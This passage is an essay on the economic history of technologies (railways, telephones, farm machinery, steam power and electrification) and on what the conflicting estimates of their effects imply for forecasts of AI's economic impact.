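NASA returned to the railway analogy half a century later. In *Historical Analogs for the Stimulation of Space Commerce*, Launius (2014) judged that the government's approach to the transcontinental railway "remains valid to some degree" for operations in orbit. He meant financing methods such as land grants, tax waivers, guaranteed bonds and contracts for services. This use of the analogy is narrower and safer, because it is easier to establish whether a land grant gets a railway built than how much richer the railway made the country. Launius left open the larger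 economic question of whether cheaper access to space is really the key to growth in space activity.

Railways were one of six precedents in the study, along with airlines, telephones, Antarctic research stations, public works and national parks. This variety is useful to someone looking for policy ideas, but it should make forecasters cautious, because six plausible analogies can support very different forecasts and the choice among them may be a matter of taste.

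### The telephone in the skyscraper and the suburb

In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected predictions made about the telephone from its invention in 1876 onwards and compared them with what happened. Some were very good. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell told investors about a system in which wires would link homes, shops and factories to a central office, and central offices in different cities to one another. At the time, people mostly rented telephones in pairs to connect two fixed points.

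William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that the telephone was less necessary in Britain than in America because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. Preece was right to ask what people would use instead, although people now quote his remark as a joke. His answer held for a while, since telephones spread far more slowly in Britain. His forecast eventually failed because he treated the price of messengers and the quality of the telephone as fixed.

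Pool found that the best forecasts combined technical knowledge of what the device could do with a market analysis of what it would cost and who would pay for it. Engineers who considered only the device did worse. Many of the most successful forecasters, including Bell and the telephone executive Theodore Vail, also had a stake in the business and some power over it, so they were partly announcing what they intended to build. An outsider using the same method would therefore have done less well than they did.

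The telephone's effect on cities was harder to judge, because people credited it with opposite effects. In 1908 John Carty, a senior telephone engineer, argued that skyscrapers would be uneconomic without it, since the lifts needed for all the messengers would leave too little room for offices. Other forecasters expected the telephone to spread cities out by letting people work and shop from a distance. Pool concluded that both were partly right. Before the telephone, a manufacturer usually kept an office at the factory, and firms in the same trade crowded into one district so that people could walk between them. The telephone let manufacturers move their offices to downtown towers while their factories stayed where they were. It also let firms leave the crowded districts.

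The telephone could help cities become both denser and more spread out because it made it easier for people to communicate at a distance, and where they settled depended on other technologies. Steel frames and lifts made towers possible, while trams and later cars made distant suburbs practical. This is another example of the interaction problem, but here the complementary technologies determine the direction of the effect as well as its size. A forecaster who knew only about telephones could not have predicted whether cities would become denser or more spread out.

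Carty's argument also relies on a weak counterfactual, in which the telephone is gone but nothing else changes, so messengers must carry every message. Without telephones, builders and tenants would have had a strong reason to install more speaking tubes, pneumatic tubes and internal telegraphs. There might have been fewer or shorter skyscrapers, but Carty's calculation doesn't show that they would have been impossible.

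The sociologist Claude Fischer improved on studies of a single invention by examining two that spread during the same decades. In *America Calling* (1992), Fischer compared the telephone with the car, using national statistics and the histories of three Californian towns. Many writers had credited both with ending rural isolation and weakening local communities. Their paths on farms were very different, however:

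| Share of US farms with | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A telephone | 39% | 34% | 25% |
| A car | 31% | 58% | 58% |

If rural life became less isolated between 1920 and 1940, the telephone was probably not the main cause, because a growing share of farms had none. Data on telephones alone would not have revealed the car as a rival explanation. Cars were spreading in those years, but so were radio and paved roads, so the comparison doesn't prove that the car was responsible.

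Fischer also found little sign that the telephone had dissolved local ties. People used it largely to keep up with friends and relatives they already had, many of them nearby. Three towns in one state are a small sample, though, and none stayed without telephones to serve as a comparison. More broadly, Fischer criticized the idea that a technology changes society from outside, like one billiard ball striking another, an image Ogburn had used in 1937. The image leaves out people's choices between technologies, such as those of the farmers who gave up their telephones and kept their cars.

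### How the selection of cases misleads

Examples like these don't show how reliable forecasts are in general. Preece's remark is famous because it was wrong. If an author published the 50 most embarrassing of 1,000 predictions about inventions, the book would read much the same whether 100 or 900 of the predictions had failed. People rarely compile the dull successes, such as the 1960s prediction that few people would pay for a video telephone.

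Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came* describes how many serious scholars between the wars believed that electricity, the internal-combustion engine and new materials were bringing a second industrial revolution. The title shows that this case was chosen because the predicted revolution failed, so we can't use the article to estimate what fraction of predicted revolutions fail.

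Studying only successful inventions causes the opposite error. Ogburn's team studied 19 inventions voted the most useful of the period from 1888 to 1913. On average, 24 years passed between the first working model or patent and practical use, another 14 before commercial success and another 12 before important use. Ogburn inferred that planners would usually have decades to prepare for an invention's effects. But every invention on the list had succeeded, so planners can't use these averages to judge how likely a new patent is to succeed. Ogburn acknowledged that most inventions fail.

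Pool's study is stronger because it covers many forecasts of one technology, good and bad. It still depends on which written forecasts survived, and because the telephone succeeded, it makes enthusiasts look wiser than a similar study of the airship would. The automation debate is a single episode, in which the government acted on one of the forecasts. It shows that a frightening rise in unemployment can coincide with new machines and have another main cause, but not how often this happens. It therefore provides little support for the claim that worries about AI and jobs must be wrong because earlier ones were.

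The cases can show how particular mistakes work. Carty left out adjustment, Preece treated a substitute as fixed, and hopes for the space programme relied on an uncertain history of railways. A forecaster can check a new forecast for each of these errors without knowing how common they are.

### Rival histories behind forecasts of AI

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether advanced AI will transform society are fundamentally disagreements about the history of technology. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect profound change, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The two camps differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or slow down.

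The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that new ones take over so reliably that overall progress is exponential. The forecaster Theodore Modis, some of whose data Kurzweil used, believes that overall growth levels off too. The early part of a levelling curve looks almost exactly like an exponential one, so a long record of acceleration fits both views. Forecasts of both kinds have been wrong. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted that progress would become a "straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted a levelling curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

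Both men extrapolated a trend without asking what had caused it. Economists have tried to identify the causes, and Fisher and Severini consider the results awkward for transformationalists. One well-known study estimated that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, so it takes more and more researchers to sustain progress. But that estimate comes from a period in which people did nearly all the research. The two camps disagree about whether it will apply once AI does much of the work, and the historical data can't resolve that disagreement.

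Fisher and Severini go too far when they say the answers to their three questions cannot be scientifically proven. Whether a machine is truly intelligent may be a philosophical question, but its effect on employment depends on what work it can do, which people can observe. They are more persuasive about the choice of precedent. Two forecasters could agree about everything current AI systems can do and still disagree about the next 20 years, because one believes railways remade the American economy and the other believes they were a moderate improvement on canals. Historians can at least test those beliefs against freight rates, maps and shipping records.

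## Railways and the question of what would have replaced them

Economists have estimated how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railways, and their answers range from under 3% of national output to more than a quarter. They used many of the same maps and freight rates, but made different assumptions about what Americans would have done instead and counted different losses.

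### The case that railways were indispensable

Before 1960, few economic historians doubted that railways had driven American growth, Lance Davis recalls in a review of Robert Fogel's book, which changed many minds. Fogel's conclusions later cast doubt on NASA's analogy between railways and space flight. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, Fogel (1962) set out the evidence for the older view before criticising it. The historian Christopher Savage had written that the settlement of the West "would scarcely have been possible" without railways. The economist W. W. Rostow thought railways had done more than anything else to start self-sustaining growth, partly because building them created modern coal, iron and engineering industries.

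Plenty of evidence showed that railways and the economy grew together. Chicago overtook St Louis as the commercial centre of the West because it had better rail connections. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as railways, but by 1889 railways carried five times as much as boats. Railway mileage rose by 160% between 1841 and 1850, while lumber production rose by 150% and pig iron output doubled.

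Fogel replied that all this showed only an association. If a canal charges $5.00 to move a ton of wheat and a new railway charges $4.90, the canal may lose all its traffic although the country saves only ten cents a ton. The collapse of the canals therefore showed that railways were cheaper, but not by how much. Fogel's count of what railways bought also made Rostow's claim about industry look weak. By Davis's account, railways were responsible for about 17% of the growth in iron output in the two decades before the Civil War, less than 5% of the growth in coal and less than 3% of the growth in manufacturing as a whole. The economic historian Douglass North had pointed out that making stoves added about as much value in 1860 as making iron rails.

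### Fogel's calculation

Fogel measured the importance of railways by what he called the social saving, the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places without them. His 1964 book, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, estimated this at no more than 2.7% of gross national product (GNP) in 1890, but only for agricultural freight, leaving out coal, manufactured goods and passengers. Agriculture was a sensible place to look for a large effect, since most other freight came from places near waterways, where railways had less to offer. Later summaries often omit that the estimate covers only agriculture. *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments* (Hornbeck 2025), for example, gives it as an upper bound of 2.7% of GDP without this qualification.

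Fogel began with long-distance trade. About ten Midwestern cities, including Chicago and St Louis, collected the region's surplus food and sent it to some 90 markets in the East and South. He concentrated on wheat, corn, beef and pork, which made up 42% of farm income, and compared the cost of shipping by rail and by water on 30 of the 825 possible routes.

Water was actually cheaper per mile. In the rates Hornbeck takes from Fogel's book, moving a ton one mile cost 0.49 cents by river and 0.63 cents by rail. But boats often took longer routes, lost more cargo and stopped when the water froze, and freight had to change vehicles more often. Fogel added an allowance for each of these costs, and for the cost of building canals, which boat charges did not cover. Railways then saved $73 million a year on long-distance trade, or 0.6% of GNP. (Davis notes one blemish. Fogel described the choice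 of cheapest routes as a mathematical problem but never solved it, and used what he assumed the solution would be.)

Railways saved much more on the short trip from the farm to the Midwestern market, because they replaced wagons. A wagon cost 23.1 cents per ton-mile, so hauling a ton of wheat 40 miles to a river cost $9.24, about as much as sending it 1,470 miles by train. Fogel assumed that without railways, farmers would have abandoned all land more than 40 miles from navigable water. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, a working paper that shares its title with Fogel's book, set out how the parts add up:

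| Annual loss without railways, 1890 | $ million | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer long-distance freight | 73 | 0.6% |
| Rent from abandoned land | 154 | 1.3% |
| Dearer local freight on the remaining land | 94 | 0.8% |
| Total | 321 | 2.7% |

Almost half of the total is therefore lost rent, although people usually describe the social saving as a difference in freight costs. Donaldson and Hornbeck checked the 40-mile rule with digital maps. Land more than 40 miles from both a railway and a waterway earned only about $4 million in 1890, so hardly anyone was farming profitably that far from cheap transport. Using the same maps, they raised the estimated rent on land that Fogel assumed would be abandoned from $154 million to $181 million.

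Fogel then asked what Americans would have built instead. He planned about 5,000 miles of additional canals, mostly in the Midwest and on the eastern plains, which would have brought most of the abandoned land (by value) within 40 miles of water. He estimated that the canals would have offset 30% of the $248 million loss on local trade, or about $74 million. Davis reports that with better country roads as well, the local loss would have been 1.0–1.2% of GNP instead of 2.1%. Adding the long-distance loss gives a total of about 1.6–1.8%.

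Whether 2.7% is small depends on the comparison. Davis summarises Fogel's conclusion as a three-month delay: without railways, Americans would have reached the income per person of 1 January 1890 by 31 March. That fits the 0.6% loss on long-distance trade but seems too short for the total loss of 2.7%, which would have meant a delay of about 16 months if income per person was growing by 2% a year. By the same accounting, even losing all American farmland would have cost only 5.35% of GNP a year, about twice Fogel's estimate.

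### Why Fogel called it an upper bound

The social saving from a technology is the difference between the price without it and the price with it, multiplied by the quantity people buy when it is available. *Social savings* (Leunig, 2010) gives the example of a million people who each pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, which is a social saving of $2 million.

Now suppose the $8 and $10 are the prices of sending a ton of freight by rail and by water, and that shippers send a million tons by rail. The social saving calculation assumes they would still send a million tons at $10, so it puts the loss at $2 million. In reality, some would sell locally or grow something else. If they sent only 800,000 tons by water, they would pay an extra $2 on each, or $1.6 million. Sending the other 200,000 tons by rail was worth between $8 and $10 a ton, so cancelling those shipments costs between nothing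 and $2 a ton. At an average of $1, that adds $0.2 million. The true loss is $1.8 million, which the social saving overstates because it leaves out these adjustments.

The social saving overstates the true gain slightly when a technology cuts prices a little, but greatly when it cuts them a lot. Leunig considers a case in which halving the price doubles purchases. If the technology halves the price, the true gain is 69% of the social saving. If it cuts the price to a tenth, the true gain is only 26%. One study found that English passenger railways had cut the cost of travel by a factor of at least eight by 1865, and Leunig calculates that the social saving would be 4.5 times the true gain to passengers. Forecasters may therefore learn little from the social saving of a dramatic invention, even when it is a correct upper bound.

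Fogel made other choices that worked against his conclusion. For example, he kept boat charges constant, although busier canals might have become cheaper to run. But this choice could also have favored his conclusion, because boat owners who no longer competed with railways might have raised their prices. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that higher boat charges would have increased the loss from removing railways by 22%.

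### Market access and the value of farmland

When economists compare counties that got a railway line with counties that did not, they measure the effect of railways on some counties relative to others, not their effect on the country. No county is unaffected, because a line that lets Iowa farmers sell in New York also takes customers from farmers in Ohio and makes existing lines more useful.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, the published version of the working paper, solved much of this problem by measuring how every county's access to every other county changed. In its simpler form, the market access of county c is

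MA(c) = Σ L(d) / τ(c, d)^θ

where the sum runs over every other county d, L(d) is that county's population, and τ(c, d) is the cost of trading with it. A value of 1.5 for τ means that transport adds 50% to the price of goods. The exponent θ determines how quickly trade falls away as it gets more expensive. If θ is 4, a city of a million people counts as about 198,000 when transport adds 50% to prices and as about 482,000 when it adds 20%. A fuller version also gives less weight to places that many other suppliers can reach cheaply.

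To calculate τ, Donaldson and Hornbeck built a digital map of railways, rivers, canals and wagon routes and found the cheapest route between every pair of counties in 1870 and 1890. They then compared changes in market access with changes in census farmland values. Land can't move, so if a county's farmers earn more from their crops after transport costs, buyers should pay more for land there.

Railway companies may have built lines where they expected growth, which would make railways look more effective than they were. Measuring market access helps with this problem because a county's access also changes when someone builds a line hundreds of miles away. Donaldson and Hornbeck's estimates changed little when they adjusted for a county's own track or used only its access to distant markets. This is fairly good evidence that the result doesn't just reflect companies choosing promising counties,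 although a region-wide boom could still have both attracted railways and raised land values.

Comperat's *Critical Reading of Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016)* gives the published elasticity as between 0.3 and 0.5, so a 10% increase in market access raised the value of a county's farmland by roughly 3–5%. Donaldson and Hornbeck then recalculated market access with every railway removed from the 1890 map and estimated that farmland would have lost 60% of its value. Converted into annual income at the mortgage interest rate of the time, this loss is about 3.2% of GNP.

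The 2013 working paper reported an elasticity of 1.1, more than twice as high, but its estimate of the loss was similar, at 64% of the value of farmland and 3.4% of GNP. This is probably because the choice of θ has two effects that roughly cancel out. A higher θ makes market access fall further when the railways disappear, but also reduces the loss from each percentage point of the fall. The estimate of the total loss therefore seems more reliable than the elasticity.

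Extra canals look like a much worse substitute by this method. Fogel's proposed network would have offset only 13% of the loss in both versions, against his estimate of 30% for local trade. Fogel mainly asked whether a farm was within 40 miles of water. But by 1890 the average farmer hauled crops only about 10 miles to a railway, so a canal 35 miles away was far from equivalent. Donaldson and Hornbeck got 31% when they used a version of Fogel's distance method, so the lower figure comes from measuring the cost of reaching markets rather than from a different map of canals.

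Cheaper wagon transport would have offset about 21% of the loss, or 20% in the working paper. But the working paper also found that better roads would have brought most of the same benefit even with railways in place. People had good reason to improve roads either way, so it is hard to argue that railways held them back from doing so.

Unlike Fogel's figure, the 3.2% is not meant as an upper bound. It leaves out gains to consumers and other industries, and any inventions that larger markets encouraged. It also takes freight rates as given. *Railroad Barons and American Economic Growth* (Pfander, 2024) instead models a freight company that can raise its prices when demand increases, and finds that the estimated effect of market access nearly doubles. Treating the whole freight industry as one monopolist is extreme, but the Supreme Court broke up two railway price-fixing schemes in the 1890s.

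### When factories are too small

Fogel's method and the farmland method both assume that the economy was otherwise efficient, so that an extra dollar spent on labour and materials would have produced about a dollar's worth of goods. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) drops that assumption. In the censuses of manufactures for 1860, 1870 and 1880, the average county's factories spent only about 80 cents on labour, materials and capital for every dollar of revenue. Hornbeck and Rotemberg infer that another 80 cents of inputs would have produced about another dollar of goods. Factories were therefore smaller than they should have been, perhaps because owners couldn't borrow enough to expand or kept output low to charge higher prices. Economists call such obstacles market distortions.

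If factories are too small, anything that makes them grow brings a gain beyond what it saves directly. A railway that leads manufacturers to use $80 million more of inputs creates about $20 million of extra value, even if no factory becomes technically more efficient. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that where market access grew by one standard deviation more between 1860 and 1880, county productivity, which they define as the value of output minus the cost of inputs, rose by 20% more. Most of the increase came from factories using more inputs, and there was little sign that they had become technically more efficient.

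This reverses the logic of the upper bound. In the example of the million tons of freight, suppose that producing each ton of goods creates $5 of value that shippers ignore when they decide how much freight to pay for. The table shows what happens if the railway disappears and the price rises from $8 to $10.

| Tons still shipped at $10 | Loss to shippers | Lost value of production | Total loss |
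|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $2.0 million | 0 | $2.0 million |
| 800,000 | $1.8 million | $1.0 million | $2.8 million |
| 600,000 | $1.6 million | $2.0 million | $3.6 million |

The top row is Fogel's social saving, which holds shipments fixed. Fogel thought this gave the largest possible loss, because shippers' own losses shrink as they cut back. But under these assumptions each cancelled shipment also removes production that was worth more than it cost, so the total loss rises as shipments fall, and $2 million is the smallest loss in the table. The economic historian Paul David made a related criticism in 1969, arguing that production might become more efficient as it grew.

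Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that without railways, national productivity in 1890 would have been lower by $3.2 billion a year, or 26.7% of GDP. The extra canals Fogel proposed as a substitute would have offset only 12% of this loss. The estimate does not include the direct savings on transport that railways provided.

The estimate depends heavily on what happens to the population. The 26.7% assumes that people would have left the United States, or never arrived, until real wages were as high as they actually were, which would have required a population 66% smaller. Much of the loss therefore comes from people who would have worked elsewhere, and the calculation leaves out what they would have produced there. If the population had stayed the same size, productivity would have been only 5.5% lower, but real wages would have fallen by about a third as people crowded onto the land near waterways.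 If the population had been smaller by roughly the number of immigrants and their American-born children, productivity would have been 14% lower.

Hornbeck and Rotemberg report a 99% confidence interval of about 24.7–26.9% for the main estimate. The interval reflects uncertainty in measuring the distortions, but not uncertainty about the population or the rest of the model, which matters far more. The estimate also applies the distortions measured in factories to farming. If only manufacturing was distorted, the loss is 16.5%. With no distortions, the loss is zero by construction, so the effect would probably be much smaller if the census missed many of the factories' costs.

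### One technology, three answers

| | Fogel | Donaldson and Hornbeck | Hornbeck and Rotemberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual loss without railways, 1890 | At most 2.7% of GNP | 3.2% of GNP | 26.7% of GDP (5.5% with population fixed) |
| What counts as a loss | Extra cost of moving farm goods, and rent from abandoned land | Lower value of farmland | Lower value of output after subtracting input costs |
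| What can adjust | Freight moves to water and wagons, and farmers abandon remote land | Trade and land values, with the population where it was | Trade, the size and location of production, and the national population |
| Share offset by extra canals | 30% of the local loss | 13% | 12% |

The larger estimates do more than correct Fogel's arithmetic. When Hornbeck and Rotemberg used their model to calculate only the loss in land values, they got 3.5% of GNP, close to Donaldson and Hornbeck's 3.2%. They reach 26.7% because they also count production that was worth more than it cost, a gain that doesn't go to landowners and so isn't reflected in land prices.

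Fogel's figure is a reasonable answer to a narrow question about the cost of moving the 1890 harvest by other means. It gives much weaker support to the broader claim that the American economy would have grown nearly as fast without railways, because that claim assumes the rest of the economy was efficient and unaffected. If Hornbeck and Rotemberg are even half right, the older historians were closer to the truth about the size of the effect, but they had not shown it. They relied on the decline of the canals, and finding a large effect 60 years later doesn't make that good evidence.

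A forecaster who says that AI will matter as much as railways could therefore mean a gain of 3% or 27%. The comparison is useful only if the forecaster says which estimate they are using and whether their AI forecast counts the same things.

### Substitutes and spillovers

Fogel was right that people would have adapted without railways, and the working paper estimates that his proposed canals would have been worth building. But the canals would have replaced only a small part of what railways did, because few farms would have been close to one. Similarly, someone who argues that firms without AI would have used ordinary software or sent work abroad needs to show how much of the same work those alternatives could do, and at what cost.

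Comparisons of firms with and without AI can miss much of its national effect because of spillovers, meaning effects on people and firms that don't use the technology. Comparisons of counties with and without railways can miss much of the national effect for the same reason. A technology's owners may also earn only a small share of what it is worth. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that railways returned 48% a year on the capital invested in them, but that railway companies captured only 7% of that return. The revenue of AI companies could be a similarly poor guide to AI's value.

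The gains from railways were large because railways expanded industries that were producing too little. Modern American manufacturing seems to have distortions at least as large, so a technology that expands it could bring similar gains. A technology that drew workers and materials out of such industries could have negative spillovers and do less good than its direct savings suggest.

Forecasters also more often want to know what would happen if a technology spread more slowly or cost more than what would happen if it vanished. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that if Americans had stopped building railways in 1880, productivity in 1890 would have been only 2.6% lower, although the network roughly doubled in length during that decade. If railways had charged twice as much in 1890, it would have been 8.7% lower. Both losses are far smaller than the 26.7% loss from having no railways at all,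 so even a correct estimate of a technology's total effect can badly overstate the effect of a delay or a higher price.

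## Farm machinery and electrification

Fogel and the economists who followed asked what Americans would have used if there had been no railways. Historians of farms and factories have more often started from an observed change, such as a rise in output per worker or the departure of farm labourers, and tried to divide it among several causes acting in the same years. Their studies have mostly given the most visible machine less credit than earlier writers did. An early observer of electrification, by contrast, would have given it too little credit, because its gains appeared so late in the national figures.

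### Reapers, threshers and new kinds of wheat

An hour of work on American wheat produced about four times as much grain in the first decade of the 20th century as it had around 1840. In between, farmers had replaced hand tools with mechanical reapers and threshing machines, and wheat growing had moved west onto the prairies and plains. Parker and Klein (1966), in *Productivity Growth in Grain Production in the United States, 1840–60 and 1900–10*, tried to work out how much each change had contributed. They built up the labour in a bushel from its parts, region by region:

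hours per bushel = (ploughing and sowing hours per acre + harvesting hours per acre) / bushels per acre + threshing hours per bushel

They then averaged the regions, weighting each by how much wheat it grew. To isolate a cause, they changed one part of the calculation to its later value and kept the others at their earlier values. Changing only the hours, which represented mechanization, accounted for more than half of the gain. Mechanization and the move west together accounted for nearly all of it. Yields per acre within each region had barely changed, so the calculation attributed almost none of the gain to seeds and pest control.

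Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode challenged this in *The Red Queen and the Hard Reds* (2002). They argued that yields had held steady only because farmers kept switching to new varieties. Insects, weeds and plant diseases spread along with wheat farming, and yields of the older varieties would have kept falling. By 1919, about 80% of American wheat land grew varieties that nobody had planted in North America before 1873. Some of these, such as the Turkey wheat that Mennonite settlers brought from the Russian Empire to Kansas in the 1870s, also survived winters and droughts that killed older varieties. Part of what Parker and Klein had counted as westward expansion therefore depended on new varieties too. In Olmstead and Rhode's revised calculation, biological innovations accounted for roughly half of the growth in labour productivity between 1839 and 1909.

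Some invented numbers, which ignore threshing, show how a constant yield can hide half of the story:

| | Hours per acre | Bushels per acre | Bushels per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1839 | 30 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 1909, as it happened | 7.5 | 15 | 2 |
| 1909 with the old varieties | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 1909 with the old tools | 30 | 15 | 0.5 |

With the old varieties, productivity would have doubled instead of quadrupling, and with the old tools it would not have risen at all. So the new varieties were necessary for half of the growth (counted in doublings), and the machines for all of it. The shares add up to more than 100% because some of the gains offset the productivity that farmers were losing to pests.

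The estimate of one half is rough, because nobody could observe how the old varieties would have done on the farms of 1909. It also assumes that farmers would have kept planting wheat that was failing. Some would have switched to other crops, so the loss to farmers would have been smaller than the loss of wheat. The objection to the earlier method holds whatever the exact figure, because comparing yields at two dates can't reveal the effect of an innovation that kept yields from falling.

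### Whether the cotton picker drove workers off the land

Workers in the United States still picked cotton by hand in the early 1940s, but by the late 1960s machines picked almost all of it. Millions of workers, many of them Black, left the cotton fields in those years. It was natural to conclude that the machines had pushed them out and driven much of the Great Migration, in which about six million Black Southerners moved to other regions between the 1910s and 1970.

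The alternative is that better-paid work elsewhere drew people away, and farmers bought machines because they could no longer find enough pickers. Under both explanations, machines increase as pickers decrease, so a correlation between the two can't show which is right. *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (Peterson and Kislev, 1986) estimated the supply of pickers and the demand for them together. In such a model, higher factory wages reduce the number of people willing to pick cotton at a given wage, while cheaper machine harvesting reduces the number farmers want to hire. It attributed 79% of the decline in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21% to the falling cost of machine harvesting.

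A farmer who bought a picker because hired hands had become too expensive counts towards the 79%, so the 21% is not the share of cotton that machines picked, which eventually approached 100%. This is a reasonable way to identify what started the change, but some of the 79% also depended on the machine. Without it, farmers facing higher wages would have had to pay them or plant less cotton, and more people would probably have kept picking. The two shares add up to 100% because the model in effect attributes this joint part to wages.

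If these estimates are even roughly right, the picker was not the main cause of the Great Migration. The dates also support this conclusion. Social History Portal's *Second Emancipation*, a review of a book on the subject, notes that International Harvester announced a workable picker in late 1942 but did not schedule regular production until 1948. By then, Black Southerners had been leaving in large numbers for three decades. The picker could still have mattered in the 1950s, but the economic historian Craig Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of that decade's Black migration to it alone.

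Later work attributes more of the loss of picking jobs to mechanization than Peterson and Kislev did. Grove and Heinicke (2003), in *Better Opportunities or Worse?*, reconstructed data for 12 major cotton states from 1949 to 1964 and found that mechanization, government farm programmes and higher wages outside farming all played important roles. The programmes are easy to overlook because they involved no new equipment. When the government limited the acreage a farmer could plant, the farm needed fewer pickers, even if the farmer owned no machine and no one nearby was hiring. A study that considers only machines and wages has to attribute the resulting job losses to one of them or leave them unexplained.

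There is also evidence that farms mechanized because workers left. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, argues that farmers mechanized after labourers had moved away from the Delta region of Arkansas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and that the mechanical cotton picker allowed cotton growing to continue without them. This order of events is only suggestive, since workers might leave because they expect machines to arrive.

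The Mississippi flood of 1927 provides a better test, because it drove people out of some counties and not others for reasons unrelated to farm machinery. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2014) compares the flooded counties with similar ones nearby. Black residents left the flooded counties at once and stayed away, and over the following years landowners there mechanized far more than those in the comparison counties. This is good evidence that losing workers can cause mechanization, although the flood may have changed farming in other ways, such as by destroying old buildings and equipment. The comparison can't show how much of the later decline in hand picking came from workers leaving, because the flood came two decades before mechanical cotton pickers were mass-produced.

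Landowners had resisted the departures because they profited from cheap labour, according to Hornbeck and Naidu. The mechanical picker spread earlier in the West than in the South, but Heinicke and Grove concluded in a later article that the South's social institutions, meaning customs embodied in its laws and contracts, did little to delay it. The regional difference also matters for the migration question, because a machine that replaced seasonal workers in California reduced national hand picking without pushing anyone out of Mississippi. Even a correct national share for the mechanical picker could therefore be wrong for the South.

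### Steam power and the division of labour

Factories raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Unlike craftsmen's workshops, 19th-century factories had steam-powered machines, but they also divided the work into smaller jobs and made goods in larger batches. In 1894 Congress asked the US Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to find out how much machinery had raised productivity. Wright's staff recorded every step in making more than 600 manufactured products, once by hand methods and once by the most modern factory methods. For a dozen garden rakes, for instance, they listed 16 factory operations and recorded that a worker spent two minutes and 24 seconds cutting the iron. They published almost 1,600 pages in 1899, but had no practical way to summarise them.

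In *Mechanization Takes Command?*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022) analysed 4,405 cases in which Wright's staff had matched a step done by hand with the same step in a factory. On average, the factory needed only 17.2% of the labour time, which made its workers almost six times as productive. Only about 55% of the factory steps used steam or water power, but the rest were also much faster than the same steps done by hand.

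This allowed a comparison within each product. If rake makers in a factory cut iron with power but inspected the rakes without it, the extra time saved on cutting is evidence of power's effect. After allowing for the speed-up common to all of a product's steps, powered steps took about 65% less time than unpowered ones. Averaged over all steps, power made workers about 1.8 times as productive, and everything else made them about 3.3 times as productive, which multiply to give the sixfold gain. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied effects become sums, power accounts for 32.5% of the gain.

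Even that may be too high, because owners presumably put power where they expected it to save the most time. Atack and colleagues therefore looked for differences in the use of power that did not depend on an owner's choice. They gave the verbs describing each step to an expert in the history of technology who had not consulted Wright's data. The expert judged which activities could have been mechanized by 1900, putting "cutting" and "sewing" among those that could and "overseeing" and "finishing" among those that could not. When Atack and colleagues used only the differences in power that this sorting predicted, power's share fell to about 24%. The adjustment is clever but imperfect, because cutting and sewing are repetitive, so specialised workers might have sped them up more than finishing even without steam.

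A second calculation compared similar products and included other differences between workshops and factories:

| Difference between hand and factory production | Share of the productivity gap |
|---|---|
| Powered machinery | 34.6% |
| Finer division of labour | 16.3% |
| High-volume production | 2.4% |
| Shorter working days | 2.6% |
| Age of the hand-production records and quality of the goods | 10.0% |
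| Kind of product and unmeasured factors | 34.1% |

Atack and colleagues do not claim that the shares below the first row are causal. The hand records were on average 27 years older than the machine records, for example, so part of the gap comes from the difference between the two periods.

Power's share could also be too low, because comparing steps inside the same factory misses any benefit that power brought to all of them. Suppose an owner needed a large workshop to make a steam engine profitable, and a large workshop made it worthwhile to give each worker a single task. The engine would then be partly responsible for the faster inspection of rakes, but power's share would include none of that gain. The division of labour would be a mediator of steam's effect as well as a competing explanation. The 24–33% is therefore best read as the direct effect of powering a step in a factory already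 organised in the modern way.

In *De-skilling* (2023), Atack and the same two colleagues used these records to study skills. They found that powered machinery did reduce the skill required, but accounted for only 7–15% of the deskilling they observed. Historians had long believed that machines replaced skilled craftsmen with less skilled operatives, and they were right about the direction of the effect but badly wrong about its size.

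### From one shaft to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long metal shaft, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. Thomas Edison's first power station in New York opened in 1882, but factories were slow to switch to electricity. It supplied less than 10% of the power used in American manufacturing in 1900 and almost 80% in 1930 (Damron, 2025, *Gains from factory electrification*).

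In 1983 the historian Warren Devine described how the use of motors changed over those decades. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally they put a motor on every machine, an arrangement engineers called unit drive, and carried the power to it by wire.

The first step saved little money. Devine estimated that energy made up only 0.5–3% of production costs, so even free electricity would have cut the cost of most goods by no more than 3%. Removing the shafts brought larger gains. Machines no longer had to stand in rows under a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work and stop carrying materials back and forth. By one estimate from 1934, moving materials took over 20% of the average factory's wage bill. Workers could also stop one machine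 for repairs without stopping the others, and buildings no longer needed heavy ceilings to support the shafts or several storeys to keep machines close to the engine.

The economic historian Paul David used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations. An owner with a sound building full of shafts had little reason to abandon it, and engineers needed time to learn how to design factories around unit drive. The full benefit therefore came only after many old factories had worn out or expanding industries had built new ones. Damron reports that David and later economists credited electrification with between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) between 1919 and 1929.

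The timing fits David's account, but a national surge in one decade is weak evidence for any single cause. New immigration laws also made unskilled labour scarcer in the 1920s, which gave owners another reason to reorganise.

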